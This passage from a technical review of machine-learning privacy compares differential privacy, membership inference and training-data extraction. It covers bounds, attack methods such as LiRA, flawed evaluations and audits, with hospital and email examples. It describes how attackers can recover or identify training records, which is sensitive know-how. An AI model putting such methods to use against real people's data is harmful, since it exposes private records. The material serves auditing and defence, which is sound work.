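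Repetition may explain why training order affects extraction less. A text that occurs once has a 99% chance of not appearing in the last 1% of training. If 1,000 copies of a licence are scattered at random through the data, the chance that none appears there is about 1 in 23,000, so the model has almost certainly been trained on the licence recently, whatever the order. Hayes and colleagues did not measure how extraction changes with a text's position in training, so the claim that order matters less for extraction rests on the studies from 2022 and 2023 that Jagielski cites.

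## What differential privacy limits and what it leaves open

Extraction and membership inference can succeed on different records, so a hospital that tests for only one may miss the other. Differential privacy seems to avoid this problem because it limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever an outsider then does with it. It caps membership advantage and counterfactual memorization at the same value, tanh(ε/2). Two 2026 papers appear to conflict on whether it also prevents extraction.

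### A ratio and an absolute probability

Liu and colleagues argue that a low risk of distinguishing members from non-members neither ensures nor requires a low risk of extraction. Differential privacy and membership tests concern how much training raised a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is.

Two toy programs show that membership leakage and extractability can occur separately. The first ignores its training data and always prints the poem "Ozymandias", so its ε is zero and it reveals nothing about membership, yet anyone can extract the poem on the first try. The second prints "yes" if a certain patient's note was in its training data and "no" otherwise, which reveals membership with certainty but none of the note's text.

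The formal proof by Liu and colleagues compares two upper limits under ε-differential privacy, one on the advantage in telling two datasets apart and one on the chance of reproducing a text. The limit on reproduction is higher at every ε if a model trained without the text would produce it more than a third of the time. The proof does not show that any model reaches these limits, so the toy programs are the more convincing argument.

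### Counting the tries an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues therefore propose a separate standard for extraction, called (l,b)-inextractability. A system meets it for a protected collection of texts if an attacker needs at least 2^b tries, on average, to make the system output any passage of l or more tokens from the collection. The idea comes from cryptography, where "b bits of security" means that breaking a code costs at least 2^b operations. If p is the chance of success per try for the most exposed passage, then

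b = −log₂ p

A level of 0 means the attacker gets a passage on the first try, a level of 10 means about 1,000 tries, and a level of 30 means about a billion. The level for the whole collection is that of its most easily extracted passage.

The definition assumes an attacker who wants a particular passage. An attacker who would accept any passage has an easier task, and the level can drop by as much as the base-2 logarithm of the number of passages. For a million passages, that is about 20 bits, so at a level of 30 bits, this attacker might need only about 1,000 tries to obtain some protected text.

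To estimate b, a tester needs the highest chance of success that any user could reach by adjusting the sampling settings. Many services let users discard all but the k most likely tokens and change the "temperature", which makes the remaining probabilities more even or less even. If the true token ranks r-th, at least r tokens, including the true one, are at least as likely as it is, so its chance can't exceed 1/r under any of these settings. A user could come close to 1/r by keeping exactly r tokens and raising the temperature. The tester estimates b by multiplying together the values of 1/r for all the tokens in the passage.

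If the digits in the planted address patient4713@example.org rank fifth, second, first and first, each given the digits before it, the chance per try is at most 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10, which gives b = 3.3. Ordinary sampling produced the address 1 time in 1,000, which would give b = 10. The 1/10 estimate is more pessimistic because it assumes an attacker who adjusts the settings perfectly at every digit, which would require knowing the ranks in advance. Liu and colleagues accept this assumption because they want a worst case.

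Their method takes little compute because one pass through a text gives the rank of every token. But when a service reveals probabilities only for its top few tokens and the true token isn't one of them, they substitute the model's own probability, so the result is no longer a strict limit. They also assume that the text's own preceding words are the best possible prompt. In a test with 200 extractions from a fine-tuned GPT-2, algorithmically optimized prompts barely beat the true 50-token opening.

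### The limit on extracting one secret

Che and colleagues ask how often an attacker can extract a secret from a differentially private model, given how easy the secret is to guess. The attacker knows the text before the secret, can prompt the model in any way and any number of times, and then submits a list of guesses. The guessing baseline, g, is the best success rate possible with a list of the same length without using the model. It accounts for everything else the attacker knows, including related text elsewhere in the training data.

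The limit follows from the two inequalities behind the tanh(ε/2) cap, with a successful attack in place of a correct prediction. If the record was not in the training data, the attack succeeds with probability at most g. If s is its chance of success when the record was there, the inequalities give

s ≤ the smaller of e^ε × g and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − g)

For a random four-digit code and a single guess, g is 1 in 10,000. If ε is 3, e^ε is about 20, and the attacker succeeds at most 0.2% of the time. For a secret that an attacker can guess 30% of the time, such as a common diagnosis, and a stronger guarantee with an ε of 1, the first expression gives 82% and the second 74%. The limit is therefore 74%, about 370 times as high as for the code despite the stronger guarantee.

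No general formula could set a tighter limit for the code, because a procedure that publishes one four-digit number, and picks the true code 0.2% of the time instead of 0.01%, satisfies the guarantee and reaches the limit exactly. When some values of a secret are more likely than others, nobody has determined whether a procedure can always reach the limit.

Che and colleagues also turn the limit into a rule for how unpredictable a secret has to be. To keep extraction below a chosen risk of 50% or less, it is enough that the secret has

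1.44 × ε + log₂(number of guesses ÷ acceptable risk)

bits, where a secret has h bits if its most likely value has a probability of 1 in 2^h. For one guess and a risk of 10%, the rule requires 4.8 bits at an ε of 1, 9.1 bits at 4 and 14.9 bits at 8. A random four-digit code has 13.3 bits, which is enough in the first two cases but not the third. A code that people choose for themselves has fewer bits, because some choices are popular.

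One test of the limit used a simple private procedure that publishes noisy counts, with an ε of 1 and four guesses. An attacker extracted a secret with an uneven distribution 41% of the time, but guessing the four most likely values without the counts would have succeeded 35.5% of the time. The attacker extracted a random 10-bit secret only 1% of the time.

### Repeated copies

The guarantee covers one record. If a patient's code is in ten notes and each note counts as a record, comparing a model trained with the code to one trained without it means removing ten records. The limit for ten copies comes from applying the formula ten times, using each result as the next baseline. At an ε of 1, the first eight steps each multiply the maximum chance by e, raising it from 0.01% to 30%. The ninth raises it to 74% and the tenth to about 90%.

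A common shortcut is to multiply ε by the number of copies. At ten copies, the resulting ε of 10 would give a limit above 99.99%. The stepwise calculation gives a tighter limit, but neither guarantees much privacy at that point.

Che and colleagues also found the exact cap on counterfactual memorization for k copies. For even k it is 1 − e^(−kε/2), and for odd k it is 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2) ÷ (e^ε + 1), which for one copy is the familiar tanh(ε/2). With an ε of 1, the limits are:

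| Copies | Cap on counterfactual memorization | Limit on extracting a four-digit code | Limit on extracting a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 0.98 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 90% | 2.2% |

With five copies of the notes, the guarantee allows an outsider to be nearly certain whether they were in the training data, but it still limits the chance of extracting the four-digit code to 1.5%. The same guarantee covers both risks, but it may give strong protection against one and almost none against the other.

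The hospital can close part of this gap by treating all of one patient's notes as a single record when it sets up the training, though this usually requires more noise. Grouping notes by patient wouldn't help with text that many patients' notes share.

### How the two papers fit together

The extraction limit also implies that if a differentially private model often reveals a secret, the secret must have been fairly easy to guess. With an ε of 1 and a single copy, extraction can succeed more than 50% of the time only if guessing would succeed more than 18% of the time. The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes this kind of secret, since it requires that a model trained without the text would produce it more than a third of the time. Their claim that differential privacy does not ensure low extraction is therefore true for guessable text, and for repeated text when each copy counts as a separate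 record. But a small ε does prevent extraction of a random secret in one record.

The two papers also measure success differently. Liu and colleagues count the queries needed to make a system print a passage, while Che and colleagues allow unlimited queries and restrict only the final list of guesses. The reconciliation concerns only half of the original claim. Nobody disputes the other half, since a model can resist extraction without differential privacy.

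Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with several values of ε. Private training lowered the share of passages that an attacker could extract, but reducing ε further did not lower it by orders of magnitude, least of all for ten-token passages. Without private training, emails from the training data were generally only a little easier to extract than emails the model had never seen. Much of the text that remained extractable was probably guessable text that GPT-2 could have produced without training on it, and no choice of ε would remove it.

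Training a model directly against verbatim copying can reduce it. In the same paper, an attacker given about four billion tries could extract 20% of book passages from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.4% after instruction tuning combined with a method called ParaPO. This training gives no guarantee about whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data.

### Hidden among decoys, or out of view

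Auditors often have no privacy guarantee to rely on, so they must test the finished model. Most of the scores they use depend only on the model's predictions along the record's own text, such as the loss or the share of tokens predicted correctly. Che and colleagues call these local scores, and prove that memorization measured this way and extraction do not limit each other.

A model can memorize a secret that nobody can recover from it. Suppose the secret is a random 12-digit number. At each step, the model gives 50% probability to the true digit and 50% to a decoy, and after a decoy it continues to split its prediction evenly between two digits. A model trained without the record would give the true digit 10% on average, so the difference of 0.4 is clear evidence of counterfactual memorization. But 2¹² = 4,096 numbers are equally likely, and even someone with the full parameters can't tell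 which one is real. With k equally likely options per step, v possible tokens and L steps, the memorization score is 1/k − 1/v, and m guesses succeed with probability at most m ÷ k^L.

Whether the secret is unrecoverable here depends on how many guesses an attacker can check. The model has narrowed a trillion candidates to 4,096, and an attacker who could check each one would find the secret. A longer secret would make checking every candidate impractical. But if the true digit were even slightly more likely than the decoy at every step, greedy decoding would print the whole number.

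Conversely, a model's predictions on the secret's own text can be the same as if the record had never been in the training data, while someone can still recover the full secret by another route. Every local score is then zero. The equality between the best membership test and the highest counterfactual memorization score still holds, because it covers all possible scores, including ones that examine the rest of the model's behavior. But an audit that uses only local scores would miss this leak, and so would the rank-based estimate of b, because it also uses only the predictions along the protected text.

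Che and colleagues deliberately constructed both exact cases. A procedure with pure differential privacy could not produce either one at any ε, because in each case some models can arise only if training includes the record, or only if it doesn't. The extraction limit also holds for every prompt an attacker might try. The two cases therefore show failures of common tests but do not contradict the differential privacy guarantee.

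Ordinary training reproduced some of this behavior. To test the decoys, Che and colleagues fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on data containing 16 secrets, each hidden among 256 equally likely paths. A loss-based test separated the secrets from new text perfectly, and the memorization score was 0.177, compared with a theoretical 0.250. Greedy decoding failed to recover the secrets, and 16 guesses per secret found 1 secret in 16, no better than random guessing among the 256 paths. However, the decoys were already in the data, and nobody has shown that training on natural text creates them.

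The other direction was only partly reproducible. In fine-tuned models with about 1.5 billion parameters, at least 98% of attempts recovered the secrets, but the local scores stayed above zero. One such score was 8 to 19 times lower than after ordinary training on the secret's own text when the secret had two tokens, but only about 2 times lower when it had twelve. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which trains reference models, still identified the secrets perfectly. Producing such a model requires control over the training run, so a hospital is unlikely to end up with one by accident.

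### What happens in privately trained models

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, DP-SGD computes how each record in a small batch would change the parameters. It shrinks any change above a fixed size (clipping) to limit each record's influence, then combines the changes and adds random noise to hide the influence that remains. The amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch determine ε.

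Measured leakage is often far below the theoretical limits. Che and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Pythia model with values of ε from 0.05 to 16 and between one and eight copies of each canary. In all 28 combinations, counterfactual memorization stayed within 0.006 of zero and extraction never succeeded. Without differential privacy, counterfactual memorization was 0.007 for one copy, 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight.

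In 11 of these combinations the cap was above 0.95, so almost no score could have exceeded it. Only eight combinations tested the theorem closely, with a cap of at most 0.2, and no score exceeded the cap. More surprisingly, the model showed no measurable memorization even at an ε of 16, which allows the chance of an event to grow by a factor of almost nine million and so guarantees almost no protection.

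At an ε of 5, Noor and colleagues also extracted none of the planted email addresses and phone numbers from their four models, using either greedy decoding or repeated sampling. This held even at 50 copies, where the theoretical limit on extraction is practically 100%. Each model had 80 different values planted 50 times, so an extraction rate of around 1% could have gone unnoticed.

When they also tested clipping without noise, the number of copies at which greedy decoding extracted at least half of the values rose from 10 to 50 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-2B, but stayed at 50 in Gemma-3-1B. Only clipping with noise prevented extraction throughout the tests.

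Measured leakage is below the theoretical limits partly because those limits must hold even for a procedure that leaks as much as the guarantee allows, like the one that publishes a code, while ordinary training isn't designed to leak. The calculation of ε for DP-SGD also usually assumes an observer who sees every intermediate update, whereas these attackers had only the finished model.

The largest test so far used VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 1 in 10 billion. They took about a million samples from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens of each, and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near-copies, which they defined as differing by at most 10%. The earlier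 Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, had all reproduced some of their training text.

Part of the difference may be due to VaultGemma being a weaker model. It answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reported an average factual accuracy score of 43 for VaultGemma on AI topics, compared with 52 for Gemma 3. Sinha and colleagues judged its overall ability comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. But a model with limited ability can still copy training text, as the 2020 attack showed by recovering 604 training passages from GPT-2.

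VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a long document counts as several records. Repeated sequences also count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. For a four-digit code in one sequence, an ε of 2 limits the chance of extraction to 0.07%, but that limit rises to 99.8% if the code appears in seven copies (both figures ignore the tiny δ). Because the guarantee barely protects repeated text, the finding that VaultGemma copied nothing is useful evidence about such text.

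The guarantee also covers only the data from the private stage of training. It did not cover the data Noor and colleagues used when they fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, and they extracted nearly half of their most repeated values. Sinha and colleagues warn that a developer who fine-tunes an ordinary model with differential privacy may call the result private, although the model can still reproduce text from its original training.

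### Equal guarantees, unequal memorization

A near-zero result for one private model does not hold for every model with the same ε. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many copies of the same language models on the same data, varying the batch size, the number of training steps and the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. They adjusted the noise so that every copy had the same ε and δ, and kept only the copies that had learned the task well.

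In one experiment, copies of Llama-2-7b were trained on profiles of fictional authors and then asked what genre each author wrote in. At an ε of 8, some copies gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned little about them. The differences between copies grew with ε, model size and the amount of data.

These results are compatible with the extraction limit, which is very weak here. A genre is easy to guess, and paraphrases had expanded this version of the data to four times its original size, so the same facts appeared in several records. Even for a single record and a genre that an attacker could guess 10% of the time, an ε of 8 allows success rates up to 99.97%. Guessable answers are only part of the explanation, because memorization of contact details from the Enron emails also varied between GPT-2 models with equal privacy guarantees.

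At a fixed ε, raising the learning rate increased memorization the most, followed by raising the number of steps and then the batch size. Practitioners make the same changes to get a more accurate model under a given guarantee, so the usual tuning tends to produce models that memorize more. Hu and colleagues found that larger batches with fewer steps reduced memorization for the same amount of computation. A lower learning rate combined with more computation also reduced it.

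They conclude that regulators cannot use ε to certify a model. Suppose a regulator tests a model with an ε of 8, finds little leakage and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. A hospital could then use a higher learning rate to train a model with an ε of 4 that reveals more than the tested one. The proven limits on leakage still hold for both models, but for guessable or repeated information they are too loose to rule out such a case.

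One possible explanation is that the formal ε is only an upper limit and some of the models were more private than others. To check, Hu and colleagues estimated each model's actual ε with a membership test on planted canaries. The estimates varied, but their rank correlation with memorization was only −0.13. The test may have been too weak to detect the true differences. The hospital could not have used this test to tell which of several models with the same guarantee would reveal the most.

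## How each measurement can mislead

The membership test in that experiment could not rank models with equal guarantees, and every other measure in use also has limits. The table compares the main measures. The fourth column gives the number of models a tester must train in addition to the one under test.

| Measure | What the tester compares | Baseline subtracted | Extra models | Average or one record | What zero means |
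|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization gap | Loss on new and training records | Loss on training records | None | Average | No average difference in this loss; some records may still be exposed |
| Label memorization | Correct answers from models trained with and without a record | Accuracy without the record | Thousands, shared by all records | One record | The record doesn't change the answer, but may change the confidence |
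| Counterfactual memorization | Any bounded score, with and without a record | Score without the record | Hundreds, shared | One record | Removing this copy changes nothing; other copies may remain |
| Membership advantage, one threshold | Members and non-members under one model | False positive rate | None | Average | This test fails; a better one may not |
| Likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) | A model's confidence with that of models trained with and without the record | False positive rate | Usually 100 to 256, shared | Either | This attack fails; a better one may not |
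| Exposure | A planted secret's rank among all candidates | None; chance gives 1 or more half the time | None | One planted secret | The true secret ranks last |
| Discoverable extraction | The model's output with the true continuation | None | None | One passage, usually reported as a rate | Greedy decoding failed; repeated sampling may succeed |
| ε in differential privacy | Possible models with and without any one record | None | None; it needs a proof | Every record | No single record affects the model |

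Exposure and discoverable extraction don't account for what the model could have produced without training on the record. Differential privacy rules out every leak from a single record only when ε is zero.

### Averages that hide the exposed few

Suppose a test always scores 0.1% of members above every non-member, and does no better than chance on the rest. The AUC is then 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. In an audit of 50,000 members and 50,000 non-members, chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.0018, so the result would look like guessing even though 50 people are fully exposed.

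The problem is easier to see at a very low false positive rate. At 0.1%, this test detects about 0.2% of members, twice the chance rate. At 0.001%, it detects 0.101%, about a hundred times the chance rate. But someone who reads "0.1% of members" may still conclude that the model is safe, and the figure doesn't identify the 50 people. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) had already argued that average-case tests cannot establish the risk to an individual record.

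Knolle and colleagues measured that individual risk on seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each record, they compared the logits of models trained with it and without it:

AUC for one record = Φ(difference between the two means ÷ √(sum of the two squared spreads))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The odd patient from the earlier example, with means of 3 and −1 and spreads of 1, gets an AUC of 0.998. The routine patient, with means of 3 and 2.8, gets 0.56.

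In every dataset, a small group of patients had very high scores even though the ordinary AUC stayed close to chance. Larger models exposed more people. In a collection of skin images, no image reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest network, but 1 in 10,000 did with a larger network of the same type. With a vision transformer, a much bigger network with a different design, 1 in 1,000 did when the images were small, and 1 in 10 did when their width and height were doubled.

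Patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often among the most exposed 1% of records as in the emergency department data overall. In a mammography dataset, findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records, although the models had learned only to predict breast density.

Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient. This choice can inflate the scores. With 100 models on each side, the score of a record that leaks nothing has a random error of about 0.04. The highest of ten such scores would average about 0.56 by chance if their errors were independent. An error of that size could explain many of the moderately raised scores, but not a score of 0.95.

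### When members are rare

Suppose an insurer tests 100,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 were in the hospital's study. The test catches 5% of members and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 50 members and 99 of the 99,000 other applicants, so only 50 of its 149 accusations, or 34%, are right. The share of positive answers that are right is called precision:

precision = π × true positive rate ÷ (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

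where π is the share of members among the people tested. Most published evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members. With π at 50%, the same test has a precision of 98%. For 95% precision with π at 1%, the true positive rate would have to be at least 1,881 times the false positive rate.

Even when a record has a very high AUC, a positive result leaves some doubt about whether a model was trained on it. If the attack's scores for models trained with and without the record follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 lets the attacker identify 22% of the models trained on the record at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the prior probability π that a model was trained on the record is 1%, a positive result is right 69% of the time.

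Precision depends on the attacker's prior knowledge as well as on the model. An insurer who knows that an applicant visited this hospital during the study starts with a higher prior π. Even with a prior of 1%, the insurer learns a good deal from a positive answer that raises the probability of membership to 34%.

### Tests that never query the model

A membership score means little if members and non-members differ in some other way. Researchers who study commercial language models rarely have a random sample of held-out text, so they often collect the non-members afterwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight test collections built in this way. They tried to separate members from non-members using only the texts, without querying any model, and beat the best published attack on all eight. Four of the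 results, as true positive rates, are:

| Test collection | False positive rate | Best published attack | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2022 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions matched for style | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific preprints from adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On the Wikipedia pages, looking for dates after 2022 beat the published attack. The Gutenberg books all dated from the same period, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces, so whether a link ended in ".htm" or ".html" could indicate when a book was added. The captions looked alike on average, but the non-members had passed through translation software that never produced certain characters.

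Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations provide no evidence about leakage from the model. The published attacks may have detected some real leakage, but nobody can tell how much of their success came from the model and how much from the texts. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models whose developers split the data at random before training, or they can at least report how well a blind test does on the same texts.

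Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, showed how much dates alone could matter. They ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, taking members and non-members from the random split that came with the training data. Except on computer code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack on the largest model reached 0.58. When they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the same attack on the same model reached 0.80.

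Weak attacks may explain part of the random-split results, which many readers took as evidence that large language models hardly leak membership. None of the five attacks used reference models trained with and without each text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues later used such reference models and reached an AUC of about 0.68 on a smaller model that had seen each text once.

Most outsiders cannot obtain a random split. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) reduces the problem by comparing Wikipedia summaries from before 2017 with versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later. This keeps the topics the same, but the newer versions may still mention later events, so the comparison also needs a blind test.

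### LiRA under ordinary training

LiRA compares each record with its own reference models, so it avoids many of these errors when members and non-members come from a random split. But the usual evaluations of LiRA make other assumptions that favor the attack. Jebreel, Sánchez and two other researchers changed several of these assumptions at once.

First, they trained the target models as a careful practitioner would, with more regularization and, in some cases, starting from a network already trained on other images. Second, they set the attacker's threshold using only reference models. Earlier evaluations had set it using the target's own scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't have. With about 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives, which in practice means none. A threshold chosen from the target's own scores therefore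 sits just above the highest-scoring non-member, and the precision is 100% whatever the share of members.

The CIFAR-10 results show the effect of these changes. The third column uses the older method of setting thresholds, and the last two use thresholds from reference models with a target false positive rate of 0.001%.

| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
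|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| More regularization | 94.1% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Better training made the models more accurate and the attack weaker. It also made thresholds transfer poorly from one model to another. With more regularization, the actual false positive rate averaged 0.033%, over 30 times the target, and varied greatly between models.

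The ratio of average loss on new images to average loss on training images was a useful warning sign. It was 71 for the standard CIFAR-10 models and below 2 for the others. Across 41 training setups, LiRA generally identified more members when this ratio was higher. A hospital can calculate the ratio without running an attack, but it is an average, like the generalization gap, so it can miss a few exposed patients.

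Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the whole experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. At the strictest threshold, two runs agreed on about half of the images that either had flagged. Together, the 12 runs flagged 4,833 different images, but only 367 were flagged in every run. LiRA's ranking of the images was steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. On average, two runs shared 330 of the 500 images in the top 1%. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 6%.

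A hospital that wants to know which patients need protection should therefore rank all of them by risk and treat a generous share as exposed, rather than trust a short list from one run. A patient whom the released model exposes is still at risk even if another random seed would have exposed someone else, because the attacker faces the released model.

These findings are compatible with those of Knolle and colleagues, who also took steps against overfitting and still found patients with near-perfect scores. The LiRA experiments measure how far an outsider can trust a positive answer about one model, while the medical study measures how strongly a patient's record shifts the models that train on it. An auditor can calculate that shift because they know who was in the data. A patient may therefore be highly exposed by the medical study's measure even when an outsider, unsure where to set the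 threshold, cannot confidently pick that patient out. For a hospital deciding whether to release a model, the worst-case figure is the safer guide, since a later attacker may have a better method or know more about the patient. The precision figures matter more for judging whether a particular accusation is true.

### The case that membership inference is a weak threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, go further and argue that these attacks pose little threat in realistic conditions. In their view, a real threat requires all of the following:

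- The data must allow an attacker to learn something sensitive.
- The target's accuracy on training data must be at most 10 points higher than on new data.
- The target's accuracy must be within 5% of the best known model's.
- The attack's precision must be at least 95% when 10% of the people tested are members.
- The attack must cost much less than training the target.

They checked 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. The attack was precise enough in 16 of the combinations, but none met all four conditions on the target and the attack.

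The count supports a fair criticism of how researchers choose their targets, but it is weaker evidence about what attackers can do. In 24 of the 61 combinations, the original papers did not report enough to judge overfitting. Also, an attack that has not been tried on a competitive model might still work on one.

The condition about computing requirements is also debatable. The review rates LiRA as too computationally demanding for most realistic settings, although training its reference models for CIFAR-10 takes only about a day. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public X-ray models with a newer attack that needed only one reference model, which they downloaded. Such an attack runs on an ordinary computer.

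The review argues that if the training data cover only part of a population, an attacker who finds a matching record can't be sure whose it is, because other people may share the same details. If the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument works well for an attacker who knows only a person's age, sex and postcode and wants to learn something else about them. It doesn't apply to the patients in the immunotherapy study, because the outsider has a full blood test that probably matches nobody else, and everyone in the study had cancer. The review accepts that revealing membership in such a group can violate privacy.

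We can therefore judge the threat better by how much the attacker must already know than by whether the data are complete. Tonekaboni and colleagues likewise argue that detecting membership does not alone show a privacy risk, and that an attack that succeeded with much less information about a person would be far more worrying. Knolle and colleagues found some evidence that this can happen. Attacks generally weakened when the attacker had only part of a record, but some emergency patients still had high scores when the attacker had only basic information such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

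Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer worked on both the review and the LiRA experiments, so the two are not independent support for the same view.

### Errors in extraction tests

Extraction tests can also overstate or understate leakage. They can overstate it when a canary is too easy to guess. Suppose testers plant 200 notes that each name one of four allergies, and the model completes 60 of them correctly, a rate of 30%. Random guessing would get 50 right on average, and 60 or more about 6% of the time. If the testers had written "penicillin" in half of the notes because it is a common allergy, a model that always answers "penicillin" would score 50% without having memorized anything.

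Testers can avoid this by choosing each secret at random from a set large enough to satisfy the previous section's rule on bits. They can also create twice as many canaries as they need, plant a random half and test the model on all of them. The success rate on the unplanted half is the guessing baseline. But a random code in an odd sentence may be easier or harder to memorize than a real patient's note, so the extraction rate for canaries is not an estimate of the rate for real notes.

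Another error comes from strings that a model prints in almost any context, such as the hospital's switchboard number. Maricato's control with an unrelated prefix removes these strings, but it can also remove real leaks. If a patient's phone number appears in a thousand notes, the model might print it after many unrelated prefixes, and the control would discard the worst leak in the data. Testers should report the discarded strings separately and check whether any belong to a person.

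A test that tries each text only once misses much of what repeated sampling would produce, and a test on a small sample can miss rare leaks. If testers try 500 notes once each and extract none, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, which would be 600 notes in a hospital with 100,000.

Finally, exact matching misses paraphrases. If a note reads "tested positive for HIV in March" and the model writes "has been HIV-positive since the spring", the model has revealed the diagnosis but the test records no match. Hallinan and colleagues use a looser comparison, sampling many continuations and measuring how much of the true text appears in matching word sequences. This catches partial copies, and their results tended to improve with more samples, but it would still miss the HIV paraphrase.

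Membership tests have the same weakness. Duan and colleagues took a set of training texts and replaced one random token in each. A loss test with a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members as members flagged none of the altered texts. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, the same test flagged about 2% of the texts, and a test with a reference model flagged 4% to 8%. Both tests were therefore less likely to flag a lightly reworded training text than a text the model had never seen.

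Judging matches by meaning would catch more leaks but also more coincidences. If a patient's chart lists drugs that treat HIV, a model may infer the diagnosis from the drugs alone. To tell leaks from coincidences, testers need to ask the same question of a model trained without the patient's notes.

### Which measure to use

**Auditing a guarantee.** Suppose a supplier claims that its training procedure satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 1. The claim covers every record, so an auditor should run the strongest available attack on the records most likely to leak, usually canaries designed for the purpose, rather than average over all records. If δ is negligible, an ε of 1 allows a true positive rate of at most 0.27% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attack that reaches 5% at the same false positive rate shows that ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9, provided that the auditor has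 ruled out chance.

An audit of a differential privacy guarantee can refute the guarantee but can't prove it. The number of training runs also limits which guarantees the audit can refute. If an attack makes no errors in 100 runs with the canary and 100 without, the true error rates could still be about 3%, so the auditor can only conclude that ε is at least about 3.5.

The test must also use the same unit as the guarantee, such as a record or a patient. At an ε of 1, Knolle and colleagues found some patients whose scores exceeded the limit for one record. This did not violate the guarantee, which applied to individual records, because many patients had contributed several.

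**Checking a deletion.** When a patient asks the hospital to remove a note from a model, the hospital should check that the altered model behaves like models trained without the note. A "non-member" result from a membership test is not enough, especially if the test's threshold was set using texts of a different date or style. Das and colleagues warn against using attacks with flawed evaluations to check deletions.

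A deletion method can also overcorrect. Models trained without the odd patient's record give her logits around −1, with a spread of 1. If the altered model gives her a logit of −5, an ordinary membership test will classify her as a non-member, but that logit is four spreads too low, which suggests that someone tried to remove her record. The auditor should therefore check for logits that are too low as well as too high.

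If the hospital wants to stop the model from reproducing the note, it also needs an extraction test, because other copies of the note may remain in the training data.

To estimate how exposed one person's text is, a tester should first gather everything in the training data that contains the person's information and treat it as one record. For extraction, the tester should measure the chance that the model outputs the text within a realistic number of tries, then subtract the same chance for models trained without any of that record. For membership, the tester should compute the AUC for that person alone across many models.

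An outsider who cannot train models has fewer options. A long exact match is still good evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failed extraction or a single membership score is weak evidence either way.

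## Whether either measurement captures harm to a person

Treating everything about one person as a single record is sound advice, but it assumes that somebody can find everything about that person. Suppose a woman's phone number appears in 50 emails in a training set. She wrote 30 of them, 12 are replies to her from 12 different people, and 8 are from 8 other people who passed the number on.

As with the address in fifty notes, leaving out any one email changes little, but the model may still reveal the number. What differential privacy promises her depends on what the guarantee treats as one unit:

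| Unit | Emails removed together | Emails with the number that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One email (record-level protection) | 1 | 49 |
| Everything she wrote (user-level protection) | 30 | 20 |
| Every conversation she took part in | 42 | 8 |
| The number itself | 50 | 0 |

User-level protection is much stronger than record-level protection, but it is still too weak here. The fifty emails have 21 authors, so a user-level ε of 1 becomes an ε of 21 for the number, which allows the chance of someone naming it to grow by a factor of more than a billion.

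### Secrets without clear edges

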